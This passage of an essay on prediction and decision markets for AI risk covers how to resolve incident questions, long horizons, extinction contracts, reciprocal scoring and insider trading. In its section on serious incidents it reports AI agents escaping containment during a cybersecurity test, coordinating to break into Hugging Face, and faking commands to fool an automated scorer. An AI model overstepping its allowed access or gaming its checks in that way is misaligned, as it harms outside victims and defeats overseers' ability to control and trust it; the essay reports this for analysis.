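A joint market could reduce confounding by listing the warning signs as another event. In the example, the price of an incident with the law is 20% after warning signs and 5% without them. A sponsor could average these two prices, weighted by the chance of warning signs, to get the correct 12.5%. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes a single market over decisions and outcomes in place of refunded bets, but without the extra event, such a market would give the same misleading 18.5% and 13%.

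The adjustment also needs good measures of danger. Suppose the market's only measure is whether companies report five near misses, and this matches the true level of danger 80% of the time. The adjusted risk is then 17.5% with the law and 15.0% without it, so the law still looks harmful. At 90% accuracy, the risk is 16.2% with the law and 17.7% without it, so the law looks helpful, but most of its benefit is still hidden. Adjusting for something the law changes, such as companies' safety spending, would also hide some of the benefit.

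For laws, the most practical remedy is to trade just before a scheduled vote, with passage, rejection and postponement as the options. Legislators may still know things from confidential briefings, and letting them trade on that information would create conflicts of interest. A legislature is unlikely to decide a national law by lottery, but a regulator could randomly choose which developers need a license first. Markets could then forecast incidents in each group, which would help with harms at individual companies but not with an accident that affects everyone.

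Model releases suit decision markets better. One company decides, it can set a date, and the people with private information are mostly its own staff, who could trade in an internal market the day before. The company could also commit to delaying one in twenty of its approved releases, chosen at random, by a month, with some bets counting only if the lottery causes a delay. Because the lottery would only delay approved releases, the company would never have to release a model it considered unsafe. An outside regulator can't get the same forecast unless the company agrees to take part. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* raised this limitation about lotteries in general.

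An industry-wide pause is the hardest case. It would probably follow an alarming event, so a catastrophe could look more likely with a pause even if pausing made one much less likely. Anyone with the power to pause is unlikely to decide at random whether to do it, and there may never be a second pause to compare with the first.

Conditional prices can still help people prepare. An emergency agency that wants to know how many incidents to expect if the law passes needs the 18.5% figure, because it will face the same danger whatever caused the law to pass. But a sponsor can't limit public prices to this use. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that public probabilities can become part of the environment in which people make decisions. Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw from the 2024 presidential race rose from about 19% before his June debate to around 50% the next day, and the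 available evidence isn't enough to tell whether the market hastened his decision. Opponents of an AI law could similarly cite the gap between 18.5% and 13% as an argument against it. Publishing separate prices for cases with and without warning signs would make that comparison harder to misuse.

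## Can a market reward forecasts of distant or catastrophic AI outcomes?

The markets described so far pay traders after someone has established what happened. That can be difficult to establish for AI incidents, and for a distant catastrophe the answer may come too late for anyone to collect.

### Was it a serious incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, shared a message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. A market on "a serious AI incident" should or should not have paid out depending on its wording.

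| Condition for "yes" | Would the break-in count? |
|---|---|
| An AI system disrupts critical infrastructure | Yes, on one reading |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| A model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |
| An AI system steals customer data | Disputed |
| AI agents get into another organization's production systems without permission and obtain credentials or private data | Yes |

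The first answer comes from the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an incident monitor entry whose assessment is AI-generated. The next two conditions come from a definition shared by California, New York and Illinois. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that the break-in arguably fell outside that definition, partly because nobody yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On August 10, a California official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. On August 26, METR reported that agents had faked some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though apparently to fool an automated scorer rather than people. The evidence available for resolving a market could therefore have depended on the day it resolved.

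According to the OECD entry, the agents stole no customer data, but Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists five customer datasets among the material they reached. METR's investigation couldn't settle this because it did not cover the extent of the security compromise.

The last condition works better because the victim could confirm it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) acknowledged unauthorized access to internal datasets and several credentials on July 16. But OpenAI only connected its agents to the attack on July 20, and told the public a day later. A question also needs separate deadlines for the event and for its confirmation. One possible version is:

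*By December 31, 2027, AI agents enter another organization's production systems without permission and obtain credentials or private data. The victim, the developer or a government agency confirms this by June 30, 2028. A panel that the sponsor names in advance decides disputed cases.*

Requiring confirmation changes the forecast. On Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents took any OpenAI model weights. That figure combines the chance that the theft happened with the chance that somebody proves it in time. Criteria can also be too strict. On Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, one trader complained that nothing would ever meet a requirement for "directly and unambiguously" attributable harm.

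### One vague event in many combinations

Suppose the running example uses a vague definition of an incident. Of the worlds without a clear incident, 20% have a borderline one, regardless of what happens with the milestone and the law. The resolver counts half of these borderline cases as incidents.

| | Clear definition | Vague definition |
|---|---|---|
| P(I) | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| P(I given M) | 0.40 | 0.46 |
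| P(I given no M) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| P(L given I) | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The prices in the last column are correct forecasts of the resolver's decisions, but they understate how strongly the events are related. The milestone now seems to multiply the risk of an incident by 2.4 instead of 4. In a market with forty events, the same vague definition would affect the 39 pairs and 741 triples that include the event. Anyone who bets on the law given an incident also can't be sure whether the market will refund the bet.

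A sponsor can reduce the problem by splitting "serious incident" into several narrow events, such as unauthorized access, deaths and financial damage. A combination market can then price "at least one of these", so users can choose their own definition. However, this adds events and dependencies to the market.

### Ten years of tied-up money

A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere values $1 in ten years at about $0.68 today. If all such traders think an event has a 25% chance, they will buy "yes" only below 0.25 × $0.68 = $0.17. They will buy "no" only below 0.75 × $0.68 = $0.51, which means a "yes" price above $0.49. Nobody wants to trade when the price of "yes" is between $0.17 and $0.49.

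| Shared belief | Prices at which nobody trades |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.17 to 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.34 to 0.66 |

If traders agree on 2%, for example, a price of 30% could last for years.

The distortion tends to push prices towards 50%, because betting on an unlikely event ties up less money than betting against it. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 trades that found this pattern in markets far from their end dates. Combinations usually have low prices, so the distortion can inflate conditional forecasts in the same way as the markups on Kalshi.

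Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket in September 2025. If the rate matches what traders could earn elsewhere, the range where nobody trades disappears. If an exchange pays 4% but a trader expects 7% from stocks, the range shrinks from 49 percentage points to 25. Contracts that pay in shares of an index fund could help such traders more than interest does.

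Maresca tested the effect of paying interest to traders in simulated markets where the traders were language models. Extending the horizon from four days to two years added 0.72 percentage points of pricing bias on average, much less than the roughly six points that theory predicted. Interest removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. The results are encouraging, but the simulation covered only two years, rather than ten, and language models may trade more rationally than people. Interest on the exchanges also depends on a position's current value, so a trader whose contracts fall from $500 to $250 earns interest on only $250, even if they are eventually right.

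### Correcting 2% to 1%

Suppose an exchange prices a rare AI incident at 2% and a trader knows that 1% is correct. A "No" contract costs 0.98 and is worth 0.99, so the trader expects to gain about 1%. A savings account paying 4% a year would earn the same return in three months.

In an LMSR market with b = 100, correcting an overestimate from 2% to 1% offers an expected profit of 0.31 units for a deposit of 69, while correcting an underestimate from 1% to 2% offers 0.39 units for a deposit of only 1. Paying interest on deposits compensates traders for waiting, but the first correction still offers a small profit and risks a large loss. The sponsor can increase the expected profit by raising b, but this also increases the worst-case subsidy.

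It also takes a long time to find out who is good at these forecasts. Suppose the true probability of each event is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 2%. The first forecaster needs about 2,000 independent questions before their expected lead in logarithmic score is twice its standard deviation.

Grouping similar rare events into one contract can raise the return on correcting a forecast. Suppose fifty developers each have an independent 1% chance of a serious incident this year, but traders think the chance is 2%. A contract that pays 1 unit if at least one incident occurs would then be priced at 0.64 instead of 0.39. A trader who corrects this price earns an expected 11.9 units on a deposit of 48. Correcting fifty separate markets earns an expected 15.6 units but requires almost 3,500 in deposits. However, the grouped contract doesn't show which developer is risky, and the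 calculation fails if many developers use the same flawed software, because their risks are then not independent. A single worldwide catastrophe can't be grouped in this way.

### When nobody can collect

A contract on human extinction has a different problem, because nobody would be alive to collect on "yes". Even a trader who thinks extinction has a 10% chance should buy "no" at any price below 1, ignoring the cost of waiting, since "no" pays whenever anyone is alive to receive the money. The price of "yes" therefore tends towards zero whatever traders believe.

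Less complete catastrophes can distort prices too. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe and k the value of a unit of money afterwards, relative to its value otherwise. The price at which a trader would take either side is

pk/(pk + 1 − p).

| Value of money after the catastrophe (k) | Price when p = 10% |
|---|---|
| 3, because survivors are poor and need it more | 25% |
| 1, the same as otherwise | 10% |
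| 0.2, because there is little to buy | 2.2% |
| 0, because nobody survives | 0% |

Conditional prices don't avoid this. The prices of extinction with and without the milestone would both tend towards zero, even if the milestone greatly increased the risk. A decision market that used such prices to choose between AI policies would be comparing two prices near zero. Someone could still buy "yes" hoping to resell it after bad news, but the next buyer would face the same problem.

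Two people can bet on extinction if the skeptic pays first, by lending money to the other. At 4% interest, someone who borrows $100 would normally repay $148 after ten years. A borrower who expects a 10% chance of extinction by then should agree to repay up to $164 if humanity survives. But the lender must also consider whether the borrower will still be solvent and willing to pay, and that uncertainty could easily be larger than the risk they are trying to measure.

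### Betting on nearer indicators

A market on distant outcomes can pay for forecasts of events that people can check sooner. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a long-range forecasting platform, compares this to how futures exchanges settle gains and losses every day instead of waiting for delivery. The platform would score forecasts periodically, using nearer indicators and the consensus of later forecasters.

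The trees study gives examples of indicators with checkable criteria. Its question about AI systems restricting people's lives resolves "yes" if, for instance, AI systems freeze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. McCaslin and colleagues set a 2030 deadline, so traders could be paid within a few years.

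However, such a market rewards people for forecasting the indicator, not for knowing what it implies about extinction. Even this question, one of the most informative for the study's superforecasters, would remove less than 4% of their uncertainty about extinction. A sponsor could add intermediate events, such as an incident in 2030 and a larger one in 2040, and reward forecasts of each link between them. The last link, from a large disaster to extinction, would still rely on judgment that the market doesn't reward.

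### Predicting another panel

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the organizer divides people with strong track records into two teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, the best strategy is to look for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

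Karger and colleagues tested a related version on ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to one of three groups. The table shows the median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

| What earned a prize | Best single estimate | Whole range of estimates |
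|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the first measure, rewarding people for matching the panel worked as well as rewarding them for accuracy. On the second, it worked slightly worse (p = .03). Rewarding people for matching the panel therefore gives them a reason to make an effort even when nobody can score their answers for accuracy.

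The experiment doesn't show that a panel can forecast extinction. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with known outcomes, and no similar record exists for human extinction. If the organizer drew the panel from the trees study, a participant would win by forecasting roughly 0.25% with the superforecasters as the panel, or roughly 16.8% with the experts.

People also have a reason to leave out information that the other team may lack. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams to address this. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams wouldn't help with a confidential result at an AI company. Everyone might also settle on an easy answer, or friends on different teams might coordinate. Choosing people who care about their reputations and keeping team membership secret can reduce these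 risks.

Unlike the conditional markets in the previous section, this method doesn't require any outcome to occur, so an organizer can ask directly what would happen if a government passed an AI law immediately. Karger and colleagues used it this way to rank 13 pandemic policies.

### Markets that resolve themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last forecast in a market as a substitute for the outcome. The market has a small chance of ending after each forecast. When it ends, most forecasters receive an LMSR-style payment, averaged over the two possible outcomes using the final forecast as the probability. With b = 100, someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% gains 8.5 units if the market ends at 25% and loses 3.7 if it ends at 10%.

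The last few people receive a flat fee because they are too close to the end for others to correct them. If the market has a 2% chance of ending after each forecast and the last ten people get the fee, each person has an 18% chance of being one of them.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if enough well-informed people participate later. The proof assumes that everyone is rational, starts from the same prior beliefs, and has information that is independent once the true answer is known. AI forecasters who rely on the same published timelines wouldn't meet the last condition, and a mistake they share could become the official answer. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but it pays them nothing.

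*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that such a market is a bubble with no underlying value. It also rejects the apparent success of a market on scientific replications, which organizers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The traders had expected real results to decide their payouts, so the case doesn't show how they would behave otherwise.

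Two newer proposals would collect evidence as well as prices. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, give an example with three equally likely explanations. One expert can rule out the second and another can rule out the third, so together they know that the first is true. But each alone would give the first a 50% chance, and if each assumes the other has the same information, the price stays at 50%. The proposed market adds a chat and pays out play money at random, with the final price as the probability that "yes" wins. The argument that people would share what they know is theoretical.

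*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling markets on questions such as which AI model is better at a task by using test questions that traders submit. Traders could influence the result by withholding unfavorable test questions, though the design limits how much they can gain. This method could work for capability milestones that people can test, but not for whether humanity will survive, which no test question can show.

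### People who know first

Staff at AI companies often know about capabilities and incidents before the public does. In early 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets including Polymarket, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI's policies prohibit this. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reports that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before the company launched its ChatGPT browser. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that insiders placed the bets.

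Exchanges have an interest in these trades because they make prices more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes how Polymarket and Kalshi courted people with inside information. But other traders may leave if they expect to lose to insiders. Kalshi has punished insider trading outside AI. It fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 after "near-perfect" bets on MrBeast videos, according to *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading* (Roberts, 2026). MrBeast's company then fired the employee (Fortune, 2026).

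In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates exchanges such as Kalshi. Its anti-fraud rule, in force since 2011, covers people who trade on confidential information in breach of a duty. Exchanges may list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate. The commission can also ban contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A question about an incident of unauthorized computer access could count as involving illegal activity, even though it is easier to resolve than a vaguer question.

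Combination markets make insider trading harder to detect. Suppose an employee learns that an incident has occurred while the market price of that event is still 0.25. Betting on the incident would earn 139 units with b = 100, but might attract attention. The employee could instead raise the price of the licensing law from 0.30 to 0.60 and expect to make 19 units without trading any contract that refers to incidents. An exchange therefore has to check related contracts too.

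### Profiting from an incident

Someone able to cause an incident could buy "yes" before causing it. At a price of 1% and with b = 100, they could earn up to 461 units. With the b of about 1,480 from the earlier example on rare events, they could earn more than 6,800. Larger subsidies attract better forecasts of rare events, but they also give people more reason to cause those events.

A sponsor can cap each verified person's total profit from an incident, including profit from bets on combinations that include it, and delay payment until investigators have identified the cause. For incidents that one person could easily cause, play money or a vetted panel would be safer.
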